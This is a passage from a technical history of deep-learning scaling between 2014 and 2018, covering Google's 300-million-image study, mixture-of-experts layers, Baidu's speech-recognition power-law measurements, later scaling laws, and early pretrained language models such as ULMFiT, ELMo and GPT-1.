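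The network scored 34.3 on COCO when it was first trained on ImageNet, 36.7 when it was first trained on the 300 million images, and 37.4 when it was first trained on both. The network also improved at classifying images, outlining objects and locating people's joints. Some test pictures had near-duplicates among the 300 million, but removing them made no significant difference.

The team also trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images to see how the gain depended on the amount of data. They concluded that performance rises with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. On their own COCO test images, a network first trained on 30 million images scored 31.9 and one first trained on 300 million scored 36.8, a gain of 4.9. If the trend held, the next 4.9 points would take 3 billion images, and the 4.9 after that 30 billion.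 Baidu's researchers described their own measurements with a power law instead.

Sun and colleagues had measured a curve, which brings their result closer to the predictability claim than anything in Dean's talks. But they had only four dataset sizes, and the largest was 30 times the smallest. More data also meant more computation, because every network went through its images four times. The network with 300 million images therefore trained for ten times as many steps as the one with 30 million. Longer training helped, since the score with all 300 million images rose from 35.0 to 36.1 and then 36.8 as training went on.

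The ImageNet result also suggests that performance depended on more than the number of images. A network trained for 5 million steps on ImageNet's 1.2 million images scored 34.5. One trained for a little under 4 million steps on 30 million images from Google's dataset, which were less carefully labelled, scored only 31.9. The two networks used fairly similar amounts of computation.

Sun and colleagues thought data was more valuable than their figures suggested, because they had chosen their training settings based on experience with a million images. A single run took two months on 50 GPUs, so searching for better settings was impractical. In his talks, Dean showed a slide on how the length of an experiment affects research, with the advice "Don't even try" for anything over a month.

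Larger networks gained more from the extra images. Replacing ImageNet with the 300 million images added 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. An earlier study of 100 million Flickr photographs had found that object detection stopped improving. Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks were too small, though its labels were also noisier. Later work supported their suspicion. The 2021 review *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* reports that a 2018 study using Instagram pictures also found logarithmic gains, and that network size limited how much several such studies could gain from their data.

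By then, many researchers already accepted that more data would improve results. Sun and colleagues privately asked several of them, and nearly all expected more data to help, though with diminishing returns. The team was surprised that the field had put so little effort into collecting more. In *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, which announced the study, Gupta (2017) urged others to try more than a billion images.

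### Networks that use only a few of their parts

In an ordinary network, every parameter takes part in processing every input, so a network with ten times the parameters costs about ten times as much to run on each example. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, found a way around this. Their team, mostly from Google Brain, included Dean and Geoffrey Hinton. They built a layer called a mixture of experts, which contains up to thousands of small networks, the experts, and a gating network that chooses a few of them for each input. For text, it makes a new choice at every word:

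1. The gating network gives every expert a score for the current input x, with some random noise added.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It converts the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Only the k chosen experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs according to the weights.

With n experts, the output is

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

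Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert not chosen. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, and k is 2. The first and third experts run, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two require no computation. With a thousand more experts, the layer would have far more parameters but would still run only two experts per input. The extra experts need memory, though, so a larger layer still takes more machines.

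During training, the gating network tends to favour a few experts, which then learn faster and receive even more of the inputs. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use. In a test without the penalty, the busiest expert handled nearly 18 times the average load and the model made clearly worse predictions.

They tested the method on predicting the next word in news text, a task usually measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. All the models below went through the same data ten times. The parameter counts exclude the layers that convert words to numbers and back.

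| Model | Parameters | Operations per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 151 million | 151 million | 34.7 |
| Experts, low compute | 4.3 billion | 8.9 million | 34.1 |
| Experts, medium compute | 4.3 billion | 33.8 million | 31.3 |
| Experts, high compute | 4.4 billion | 142.7 million | 28.0 |

The first two rows show the benefit of extra parameters, since the low-compute model slightly beat the earlier one while using 6% as much computation per word. The models in the last three rows have almost the same number of parameters, and their results improved with more computation. After this work, the "bigger models" on Dean's slide could mean models with more parameters or models that use more computation.

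For the largest test, the team used 100 billion words from Google's news collection and kept the computation per word roughly constant. Perplexity fell as they added experts, up to 65,536 experts and 68 billion parameters. At that size, it was 39% lower than for an ordinary model with the same computation. Perplexity rose when they doubled the number of experts, which brought the model to 137 billion parameters. Shazeer and colleagues thought that each input might by then be using too small a share of the network. The advantage of more parameters was greater after training on 100 billion words than after 10 billion, as Dean's rule would suggest.

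The method also worked for translation. On the English-to-French test that Sutskever and colleagues had used for sequence-to-sequence learning, a model with 8.7 billion parameters scored 40.56. Google's recent system had scored 39.22 with more than twice the computation per word. Shazeer and colleagues wrote that their goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, which "should be possible by adding more hardware". Google researchers including Shazeer passed a trillion parameters in 2021 with the Switch Transformer, but they had also simplified the routing so that each word went to only one expert.

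### Products and perception

Dean's talks were mostly about what neural networks could do for Google. In the abstract of a February 2015 talk, he gave the original aim as progress on "various perceptual tasks" (Dean (2015), in *Building More Intelligent Computer Systems with Large-Scale Deep Learning*) and listed uses such as speech recognition, translation and predicting clicks on advertisements. In his 2016 slides, he reported that neural networks had cut speech recognition errors by more than 30%, and that a network had become the third most important signal in ranking search results. By February 2016, a network was writing more than 10% of the replies people sent from the mobile version of Inbox, Google's email app. These uses gave Google good reason to keep buying computers, whether or not scale would lead to general intelligence.

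Even the stronger claim that Dean had made with Sutskever, about tasks that take a tenth of a second, covered only perception. In his slides for the 2016 and 2017 talks, Dean did not mention artificial general intelligence or give a date for human-level AI. He may have expected more than he put on slides written for engineers and customers.

The talks became more ambitious. By mid-2016, Dean was describing the group's work as "long term artificial intelligence research". In 2017 he asked whether a hundred times more computation could replace human expertise in designing networks, and ended the question with three question marks. He also proposed, under the heading "Where are we trying to go?", a single large model that would handle hundreds to millions of tasks, using only a small part of itself for each. Such a system would be much more general, but it relied on new designs as well as scale,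 because the model would have to learn which parts to use for each task and add new parts over time.

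## Baidu's measurements of how error falls with data, 2014 to 2017

Dean's chart of accuracy against scale had no numbers on its axes. Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu supplied some, first for speech recognition in 2015 and then for four kinds of task in 2017. They claimed that scale improves results predictably, and they gave a curve that other people could check. The slope of that curve also showed how much more data each further improvement would need.

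### Andrew Ng's engine and fuel

Baidu hired Andrew Ng in May 2014 to run its research. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), the company planned to spend $300 million over five years on a new laboratory and a development office in Silicon Valley. Adam Coates, whose Stanford team had repeated Google's cat experiment on graphics cards, led the laboratory. Bryan Catanzaro, who had worked with Coates on large networks while at Nvidia, was its first employee after Ng and Coates. The Next Platform reported that the team started with no infrastructure and built a working speech recogniser in a few months.

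In an interview with Harris (2015), *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, Ng argued for scale by comparison to a rocket, with large computers as the engine and data as the fuel. A small engine with plenty of fuel won't leave the ground, and a huge engine with little fuel won't reach orbit. He said that for a decade the supply of data had grown faster than researchers' ability to use it, and that computers were now catching up. He called the view that computing power and data drive much of the progress in machine learning "an unpopular opinion in academia".

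In *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning*, a talk from his Baidu years, Ng drew a graph much like Dean's, but with separate curves for small and large networks. On it, older methods level off as the data grows, and only a large network keeps improving. Ng said that when data is scarce, the order of the methods is not well defined, because the best result may come from whoever puts more work into designing features by hand.

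Ng also drew a working rule from the graph. If people make 1% errors on a task and a network makes 5% on its own training examples, the network is probably too small, and the engineer should try a bigger one or train it longer. If the network overfits, the engineer should collect more data. The rule fails when that data does not exist. Ng's example was estimating a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. There were too few labelled X-rays for a network to learn the whole task, so it made more sense to have a network find the bones and then calculate the age from their lengths.

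None of this was a claim about general intelligence. In *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks* (Garling, 2015), Ng said that deep learning was good at mapping an input to an output, but that "learning concepts is going to be hard". He told Harris that researchers had not yet found the right ideas for learning without labels, although this was one of the main things he and Coates had set out to work on. Ng had been bolder in a private 2010 proposal to Google, which, according to a later TIME profile, suggested that training networks on vast amounts of data and computing power could lead to AGI. In the same profile, he was "very confident" that scaling up existing language model designs would not be enough by itself.

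### The first Deep Speech system

Speech recognisers in 2014 were chains of separate parts. One part extracted features from the sound, another matched them to phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), and others turned the phonemes into words. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) replaced most of the chain with one network that turned sound into letters. Ng recalled a linguist yelling at him in public over the idea that a recogniser could do without phonemes.

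The network read a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. For each moment it gave a probability to every letter, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank". A transcript does not show when each letter was spoken, so training raised the total probability of all the sequences that give the right text. If "-" is the blank, merging repeated letters and then removing blanks turns both "cc-aat" and "c-a-tt" into "cat". A separate language model, built from 220 million phrases, then corrected spellings such as "bostin".

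Hannun and colleagues chose the design for its speed on GPUs. They used only one recurrent layer, which carries information from one moment to the next, and avoided LSTMs because these were slow to compute. They wrote that earlier results with very large networks had inspired them to make "scalable design choices" before refining the algorithms.

They also needed more recordings than public collections offered, so they gathered 5,000 hours of people reading aloud, which brought their total to about 7,400 hours. They mixed in background noise from public videos, adding new noise to the same speech on every pass, and counted the result as more than 100,000 hours of training data. In a comparison on 5,000 hours of speech, adding noise cut the word error rate on noisy recordings from 28.7% to 22.6% and made almost no difference on clean ones. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing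 and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

The results on Switchboard, a standard test of telephone conversations, look much like Ng's graph. With 300 hours of training speech, Deep Speech had an error of 25.9%, far worse than the 18.4% of the best conventional system. With 2,300 hours, its error fell to 16.0%, the best published result. A conventional system from another team had improved only from 20.5% to 19.9% when its training data grew from 300 to 2,000 hours. The comparison somewhat overstates how much Deep Speech gained from the extra data, because the 16.0% came from four slightly larger networks combined and the 25.9% from a single one. Hannun and colleagues expected further gains from more computing power and data, but they did not say how large.

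### Word error against hours of speech

Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, measured how speech recognition error fell as training data increased. They trained the same 68-million-parameter network on random samples of different sizes from their English recordings and tested each version on ordinary and noisy speech. Dario Amodei, listed first alphabetically, later traced his belief in scale partly to his time at Baidu.

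| Hours of training speech | Error, regular set | Error, noisy set | Exponent since the row above (regular set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% | |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% | −0.33 |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% | −0.24 |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% | −0.22 |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% | −0.17 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, checks whether the results follow a power law. If error is proportional to hours^β, then between any two rows

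β = log(ratio of errors) / log(ratio of hours)

From 120 to 1,200 hours, the exponent is log(13.80/29.23) / log(10) = −0.33. It shrinks steadily in magnitude from row to row, whereas a true power law would have the same exponent throughout. The best straight line through all five points on logarithmic axes has a slope of −0.27, or 47% fewer errors for each tenfold increase in data.

Amodei and colleagues described the results as a power law in which error falls by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. That is right for the step from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, where error fell by 39% on the regular set and 41% on the noisy one, but it understates the step from 120 to 1,200 hours, where error fell by 53% and 55%. Someone who expected the next tenfold increase to bring the same improvement as that earlier step would have predicted an error of 6.5% on the regular set at 12,000 hours, and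 the actual error was 30% higher.

One likely reason for the flattening is that the network stayed the same size. In a separate experiment, the team kept all the data and varied the size of the layers. Enlarging one design from 18 million to 100 million parameters reduced its error from 10.59% to 7.78% on the regular set and from 21.38% to 14.17% on the noisy one. The largest network was the best, so 68 million parameters were too few to make full use of 12,000 hours of data.

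Design mattered about as much as size over this range. With parameters fixed at 38 million, the team replaced one wide recurrent layer with seven narrower ones and added batch normalization, which keeps the signals between layers in a steady range. This cut the error from 13.55% to 9.52%, a 30% reduction, compared with 27% from the 5.6-fold increase in parameters. The complete Deep Speech 2 system made 43% fewer errors than its predecessor on an internal test. It was trained on only about 60% more recorded speech, which would reduce errors by around 12% according to the fitted curve, so most of the improvement must have come from the larger and better network.

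Training one Deep Speech 2 model took three to five days at about 50 trillion operations a second, or roughly 0.15 to 0.25 petaflop/s-days, at least 25 times as much compute as AlexNet. Amodei and colleagues also compared the system with people, which bears on the claim that large networks can match people at fast perception. They paid two workers to transcribe each test clip and kept the better transcript. Deep Speech 2 made fewer errors than the workers on three of four tests of clear, read speech. In real background noise it got 21.79% of words wrong, compared with 11.84% for the workers, and it clearly trailed them on most foreign and regional accents. The team suspected that more varied speakers, microphones and surroundings would help more than more hours of the same kind of speech, but they lacked the labels to test this.

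### The same curve in four kinds of task

Two years later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu tested whether speech was a special case. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports experiments in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition that used about 50 years of GPU time in total. The researchers took it as "widely believed" that more data and larger models improve accuracy, and wanted to know by how much.

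Their method avoided the main weakness of the Deep Speech 2 table:

1. They shuffled a large training set and took samples of increasing size, for example 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of it.
2. On each sample they trained many versions of a leading network, with different numbers of parameters and often different training settings.
3. They kept the version with the lowest error on a fixed set of examples that no network had trained on.
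4. They plotted these lowest errors against the size of the sample and fitted the curve error = α × m^β, where m is the number of training examples.

The second step is important because a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. In translation, error fell as a power law of the amount of data for networks with 17 million and 48 million parameters, then levelled off. In speech, a network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of recordings and one with 6 million at around 860. If capacity grows in proportion to parameters, a network with 68 million would level off between 7,000 and 10,000 hours. This estimate is rough because the networks differed in design, but it fits the small gain Deep Speech 2 made between 6,000 and 12,000 hours.

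Hestness and colleagues divided the full curve into three regions. In the first, the network has too little data to do better than guessing. On ImageNet, this region lasted until there were about 25 images per category. In the second, the power-law region, each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the errors. In the third, the region of irreducible error, more data does not help because the labels are wrong or the input does not contain the answer. The team had reached this third region only in toy problems, not in any real task.

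Earlier researchers had found similar curves in single tasks. Hestness and colleagues cited a 2001 study in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs on up to a billion words of text to choose between easily confused words. Those results also appear to follow a power law. The Baidu team's new finding was that the same power-law form appeared in four very different tasks.

### How much data it takes to halve an error

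Halving the error means halving m^β, which takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data. For speech, where the exponent β is −0.299, that is 2^3.34, or about 10 times as much. The first three columns below come from Hestness and colleagues, and the other two follow from the exponents.

| Task | Error measure | Exponent | Fall in error with 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
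| Predicting the next word | Loss | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | Wrong word pieces | −0.128 | 26% | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Image classification | Best guess wrong | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Image classification | All five guesses wrong | −0.488 | 68% | 4 times |

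When the exponent is small, a slight change in it greatly changes the amount of data needed. A second type of word model had an exponent of −0.070 instead of −0.066, which reduces the data needed to halve the error from 36,000 times as much to 20,000 times. The last two rows come from the same image networks, so their exponents differ only because the error is measured differently.

Theory at the time predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, meaning that halving the error would take four times or twice the data, respectively. Nearly all the measured exponents were much closer to zero, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why. They suspected that the exponent depends on the structure of the task.

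Scale looked like a good way to reduce error for speech and images but a very poor one for language. The largest training set for the word models was 40% of a collection of about a billion words. By these figures, halving their loss would take 36,000 times as much text, or more than ten trillion words. Developers of language models now train on that much. But it may be impossible to halve the word models' loss with any amount of text, because language is partly unpredictable.

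The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so halving the loss means taking the square root of the perplexity, for example from 36 to 6. Suppose a typical sentence could continue with about ten equally likely next words. Even a perfect predictor would then have a perplexity of about 10, so no model could reach 6.

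A floor of this kind also makes progress look slower than it is. If a loss of 4 includes 2 that is irreducible, and the other 2 falls with an exponent of −0.2, ten times the data brings the total down to 3.26. A power law fitted to the total would then have an exponent of only −0.09. The exponents for language may be small partly because much of the measured loss is irreducible. The exponent also doesn't show what a given fall in loss is worth, since a model that predicts words slightly better may be able to do something new that the curve doesn't measure, such as answer a question.

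### Better designs lowered the curve but did not steepen it

Most surprisingly, Hestness and colleagues found that as the data grew, different networks on the same task improved at about the same rate, although one was often better by a constant percentage. Two very different speech networks had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. Deepening a word model from two layers to four made it about 1.5% worse at every dataset size. Changing the training algorithm for character models reduced the loss by about 5% and left the exponent almost the same.

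Model design still matters, particularly for language, because a better design replaces more data where the error curve is flatter. A design that lowers error by 10% at every data size helps as much as 1.4 times the data in speech, where the curve is steep, and about five times the data in word prediction, where it is nearly flat.

The evidence for a fixed exponent was also fairly narrow. The team compared different types of network only in word prediction and speech. They used one family of networks in many sizes for images, and a single design for translation. All the language and speech models processed their input one step at a time, as LSTMs do. None was a transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most large language models now use.

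In every task, errors on the largest training sets also tended to drift above the power-law trend. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to limited memory and the difficulty of training large networks, and a more thorough search for good training settings closed most of the gap for the word models. They recommended using the power law to find faults in training, which is good practical advice but makes the law harder to refute. Researchers who adjust any model with errors above the trend until it matches will tend to confirm the trend. They could also mistake an approaching floor in the error for a training fault, since both would look much the same at first.

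Hestness and colleagues claimed that error falls predictably as training data grows, and they had good evidence for this within the range they measured. Their largest training sets were 100 to 1,000 times the size of their smallest. Halving the loss of the word models would take 36,000 times as much data if the trend held, which is far beyond that range. The team did not forecast that any task would reach human level, and they expected real systems to eventually reach a limit set by irreducible error.

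The team thought its results had immediate uses. A company could estimate the data and computing power needed for a target accuracy before paying for them, and a chip designer could estimate how much a faster chip would improve accuracy. *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a blog post named after the paper, called it "a really wonderful study" that could affect company strategies. Hestness promoted the idea to engineers that September in a talk called *Your deep learning applications want scale* (2018), and three members of the team wrote a guide to training larger models faster, *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*.

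### Logarithms, power laws and the later scaling laws

Hestness and colleagues found it curious that Google's researchers had described the gains from 300 million images as logarithmic. Extending Google's COCO scores for 30 and 300 million images to 3 billion gives 41.7 on a logarithmic curve and 41.4 on a power law, counting the distance to 100 as the error. At 30 billion, the scores would be 46.6 and 45.6. Nobody could have told the two curves apart with the data available. Only the logarithmic curve would eventually pass 100, the highest possible score.

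*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, is the best-known successor to Baidu's work. It reported that the loss of language models falls as a power law with model size, data and training compute, in some cases over a more than ten-million-fold range. Amodei was the last of its ten authors. The exponent for data was about −0.095, close to Baidu's for character models. As in Baidu's work, details of the network's shape, such as its depth and width, made little difference within a wide range.

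The new question was how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the answer, the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is 5.4 times as large and trains on only 1.9 times as much text. Baidu's team had found that the best model for a dataset grows more slowly than the dataset, by about 4.9 times when the data grows tenfold. The two results do not directly conflict, because Baidu's team looked for the model with the lowest error on a given dataset, regardless of how much compute it needed.

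In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go into a model 3.2 times as large and 3.2 times as much text. One of their fits was

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word pieces in the training text. The first term is the irreducible loss that Baidu's curve for language left out. With the floor separated, the part of the loss due to limited data falls much faster than Baidu's exponents suggest, and halving it takes about 12 times the data instead of thousands of times. But the numbers are fragile. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same formula to data they reconstructed from the paper's graphs in 2024, they got an exponent of about 0.37 for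 data instead of 0.28, which would make it about 6.5 times.

On all these curves, each extra unit of data or compute reduces error less than the one before, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. Changing the exponent would therefore help more than almost any amount of hardware. Hestness and colleagues had found nothing that changed it and suggested that researchers try altering the data, for example by filtering it. Ben Sorscher and colleagues tried this in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), ranking training images by how much a network could learn from them and discarding the least useful. On several image datasets, error then fell faster than a power law as the selected dataset grew, though the method needs a good way to rank the examples.

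Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that loss falls more steeply with training compute for transformers than for LSTMs, which is evidence that a new design can change the slope. Many other innovations they examined barely changed the exponent. Baidu's rule thus seems to hold for most changes researchers make to a network, but not for the transformer, the change that mattered most for language. Hestness and colleagues had advised testing new designs on small datasets because they expected the best one to stay ahead as the data grew. But when slopes differ, the curves can cross, and a test on a small dataset can pick the wrong design.

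## Language models trained on unlabelled text, 2015 to 2018

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers found that networks trained to predict text did better at other tasks, such as judging reviews and answering questions, and needed fewer labelled examples to learn them. A language model could therefore be useful for more than predicting words, which Baidu's curves suggested would improve only slowly with scale, since halving a word model's loss would take thousands of times more text. Several of these researchers wrote at the time that larger models or more text would bring further gains. In their own experiments, the choice of text or the design of the network often appeared to matter as much as scale.

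### How text provides its own answers

A language model works like the second LSTM in Sutskever's translation system, but without an English sentence as input. It gives a probability to every word that might come next, and training raises the probability of the word the writer used. Nobody has to label the text, and a million words give about a million training examples.

Some researchers expected models to gain general knowledge by learning to predict text, because many kinds of knowledge help with prediction. Completing "She has one cat and he has two ___" mainly requires grammar, since the answer must be plural. "The river that runs through Paris is the ___" requires a fact. "The plot was dull, the acting was worse, and I left the cinema feeling ___" requires some sense of the writer's mood. Learning any of these lowers the loss, so gradient descent can produce them without anyone programming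 them in.

In 2015 it was unclear how much a network could learn from unlabelled text, or whether the approach would work at all. A network can remove much of its loss by learning spelling and common phrases, while a fact about Paris helps it predict very few words. Dean's argument for bigger networks applies here, since they have room for rare patterns as well as common ones. At the time, Yann LeCun was making a broader case for unsupervised learning, but Sutskever still found the subject incomprehensible.

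### A head start for classifiers

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le at Google trained an LSTM on unlabelled text, then used its weights instead of random ones to initialise a classifier. In the first stage, they trained the LSTM either to predict the next word or, as an autoencoder, to reconstruct a whole document, as Google's cat network had reconstructed images.

Dai and Le tested both next-word prediction and the autoencoder on IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labelled as positive or negative. An LSTM with random starting weights misclassified 13.5% of the test reviews. Pre-training on next-word prediction reduced this to 7.6%, and pre-training with the autoencoder reduced it to 7.2%, slightly better than the previous record of 7.4%. Pre-training also made larger networks practical, because without it training broke down when they added more units.

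Dai and Le found their best evidence for the value of more unlabelled data in one-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. With no outside text, the autoencoder method had an error of 20.3%. This fell to 18.6% when they added unlabelled IMDB reviews to the first stage, and to 16.7% when they instead added 7.9 million Amazon film reviews. A rival system had reached 14.6% using 215,154 labelled phrases, so the unlabelled text made up for much, but not all, of the missing labelling. They concluded that more unlabelled data can improve supervised learning, but did not claim the same for larger networks.

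They also expressed the doubt about surface patterns, writing that next-word prediction may have done worse than the autoencoder on IMDB because it is "a short-term objective" that trains a network to predict only the next few words. Their other results do not clearly support this explanation. The autoencoder also did better on Rotten Tomatoes, but next-word prediction had a lower error rate in sorting newsgroup messages (15.3% against 15.6%) and Wikipedia summaries (1.5% against 2.3%).

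### "Size matters"

Three months later, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) argued for larger models in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*. The Google Brain team trained LSTMs on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a public collection of about 0.8 billion words. The best earlier single model had a perplexity of 51.3 and 20 billion parameters.

| LSTM | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
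| 512 units | 0.82 billion | 54.1 |
| 1,024 units | 0.82 billion | 48.2 |
| 2,048 units | 0.83 billion | 43.7 |
| 8,192 units, no dropout | 3.3 billion | 37.9 |
| 8,192 units, with dropout | 3.3 billion | 32.2 |
| Two layers of 8,192 units | 1.8 billion | 30.6 |
| Two layers, words read as letters | 1.04 billion | 30.0 |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to size here because the vocabulary had 793,471 words, and most of the parameters in the small models were in the tables that convert words to numbers and back. Going from 512 to 2,048 units barely changed the parameter count but reduced perplexity by a fifth. The last model built its representation of each word from its letters, which replaced one of the tables and removed hundreds of millions of parameters.

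Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote, "Unsurprisingly, size matters", and reported that their best models were the largest that would fit in a GPU's memory. They also believed that a very good model of human language "will require large models, and thus large amounts of data". They were plainly making the improvement claim for language, three years before GPT-2. But method also affected the results in the table. Dropout alone took 5.7 points off the perplexity of the 8,192-unit model, and an older type of recurrent network did about 5 points worse than an LSTM of similar size.

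The team wrote that language models trained on vast amounts of data "compactly extract knowledge", and pointed to a model trained on film subtitles that could answer simple questions about people or the colours of objects. But their own experiments measured only perplexity. The sentences their models generated were fluent but not always sensible, and one put Hever Castle, which is in southern England, on Long Beach. The benchmark also presents its sentences in random order, so a network could not learn from it how one sentence leads to the next.

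### The unit that tracked sentiment

Jozefowicz and Sutskever had both moved to OpenAI by the time they worked with Alec Radford on *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Earlier networks trained on unlabelled novels had done badly at tasks such as judging product reviews, and the three researchers suspected that the networks were too small and that novels were the wrong text.

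They therefore trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, which contained 38 billion characters. The model predicted one character at a time and went through the reviews once, which took a month on four GPUs. Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data* lists the model as having 86 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Google's best model.

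To test what the network had learned, the team ran new reviews through it and recorded the values of all 4,096 units at the end of each one. They then used labelled reviews to fit a linear classifier to these values. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier matched the earlier result with only 232 labelled examples, while the 30 models had used 6,920.

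The classifier relied on very few units, and almost entirely on one. A simple cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.3% of IMDB reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. Holding the unit at its positive extreme also made the network write mostly favourable reviews, while holding it at its negative extreme produced mostly complaints.

OpenAI wrote that its researchers were "very surprised" by the effect. They believed it was "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict the next step, and suggested that larger models might improve the results further. They also acknowledged that the underlying phenomena "remain more mysterious than clear".

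The experiment was weak evidence that larger models do better, because the team reported sentiment results for only one large model. It was stronger evidence that the choice of training text matters. The network set records on film and product reviews but had no clear advantage in telling subjective sentences from objective ones. It did poorly at judging how closely two image captions are related. Its scores on that task had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.87 for the best system. Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect anything else from a network trained only on product reviews.

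They also found what they called a "capacity ceiling" on Yelp reviews of businesses. Accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.2%, just below the 95.6% of a linear classifier that uses only common words and short phrases. The researchers blamed the narrow range of training text, the difficulty of remembering a long review character by character, and the simplicity of the classifier, among other things. They recommended a larger, better-designed model and more varied text.

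The IMDB result could also support the view that prediction captures only surface patterns. An older method that looks for phrases of up to three words was right 91.9% of the time, almost as often as the sentiment unit, so the tone of a review is mostly visible in its wording. It was still remarkable that the network had combined these clues into one number without training on labels. *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, a later re-examination of the unit, advised caution in reading meaning into single neurons.

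### General text for many tasks

Amazon reviews worked well for judging reviews, but most tasks have no huge collection of matching text. In early 2018, two groups pre-trained on general text instead. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, called their method ULMFiT. It has three stages:

1. An LSTM with three layers learns to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia.
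2. The same network continues with next-word prediction on text from the task, such as film reviews.
3. The network gets new output layers and learns from the labelled examples.

Earlier attempts had failed at the last stage. A 2016 study had found that fine-tuning, meaning further training of an already trained network on a new task, failed in language when the new task was unrelated to the original one. Networks also tended to lose what they had learned from unlabelled text. Howard and Ruder reduced this problem by training only the last layer at first, then adding the earlier layers one at a time. They also made each layer's step size 2.6 times smaller than that of the layer after it, so that the earliest layers, which held the most general features, changed least.

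ULMFiT lowered the error on IMDB from the previous best of 5.9% to 4.6%. With only 100 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labels. Howard and Ruder said that a "lack of knowledge of how to train them effectively" had held back the fine-tuning of language models. Their tests on IMDB support this, since their way of training the classifier cut the error from 6.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 5.0%, while leaving out pretraining on Wikipedia raised it only to 5.6%. Pretraining mattered much more on a small collection of 5,500 questions, where it cut the error from 10.7% to 5.7%.

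The two researchers called next-word prediction a counterpart of ImageNet for language, because it draws on many aspects of language and almost unlimited data is available for it. They expected more varied text and better language models to help, but left both to future work. The Wikipedia text they used was about an eighth the size of the benchmark Google had used two years earlier.

The other system, ELMo, came from Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. Most systems at the time represented each word by a fixed list of numbers, so "bank" looked the same in "river bank" and "bank loan". ELMo computes a new list for every occurrence. One LSTM predicts each word from the words before it and another from the words after it. The list for a word is a weighted sum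 of what the layers contain at that point:

ELMo = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

Here h₀ describes the word alone, and h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two LSTM layers. The system for the final task learns the weights s₀, s₁ and s₂, which add up to 1, and the overall factor γ. It uses the resulting weighted sum as extra input.

Adding ELMo to existing systems set records on all six tasks the team tried. On SQuAD, a test of finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8 out of 100. Peters and colleagues said they focused on large models because earlier work had shown the value of large-scale training. But they also wanted to limit the computation needed to use ELMo, so they halved the dimensions of Google's best single model from 2016. ELMo's perplexity was 39.7, much worse than the Google model's 30.0. The records therefore did not require the largest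 language model available, though a larger one might have done better.

### GPT-1 and BERT

GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, replaced the LSTM with a transformer. An LSTM's memory of early words can fade. In a transformer, each layer calculates how relevant the other words in the passage are to each word, and mixes in information from them in proportion to their relevance. This step, called attention, connects distant words directly. Training can also process all positions at once, which suits GPUs. In GPT-1, each word receives information only from earlier words, because the model is trained to predict the next word and would otherwise have access to it.

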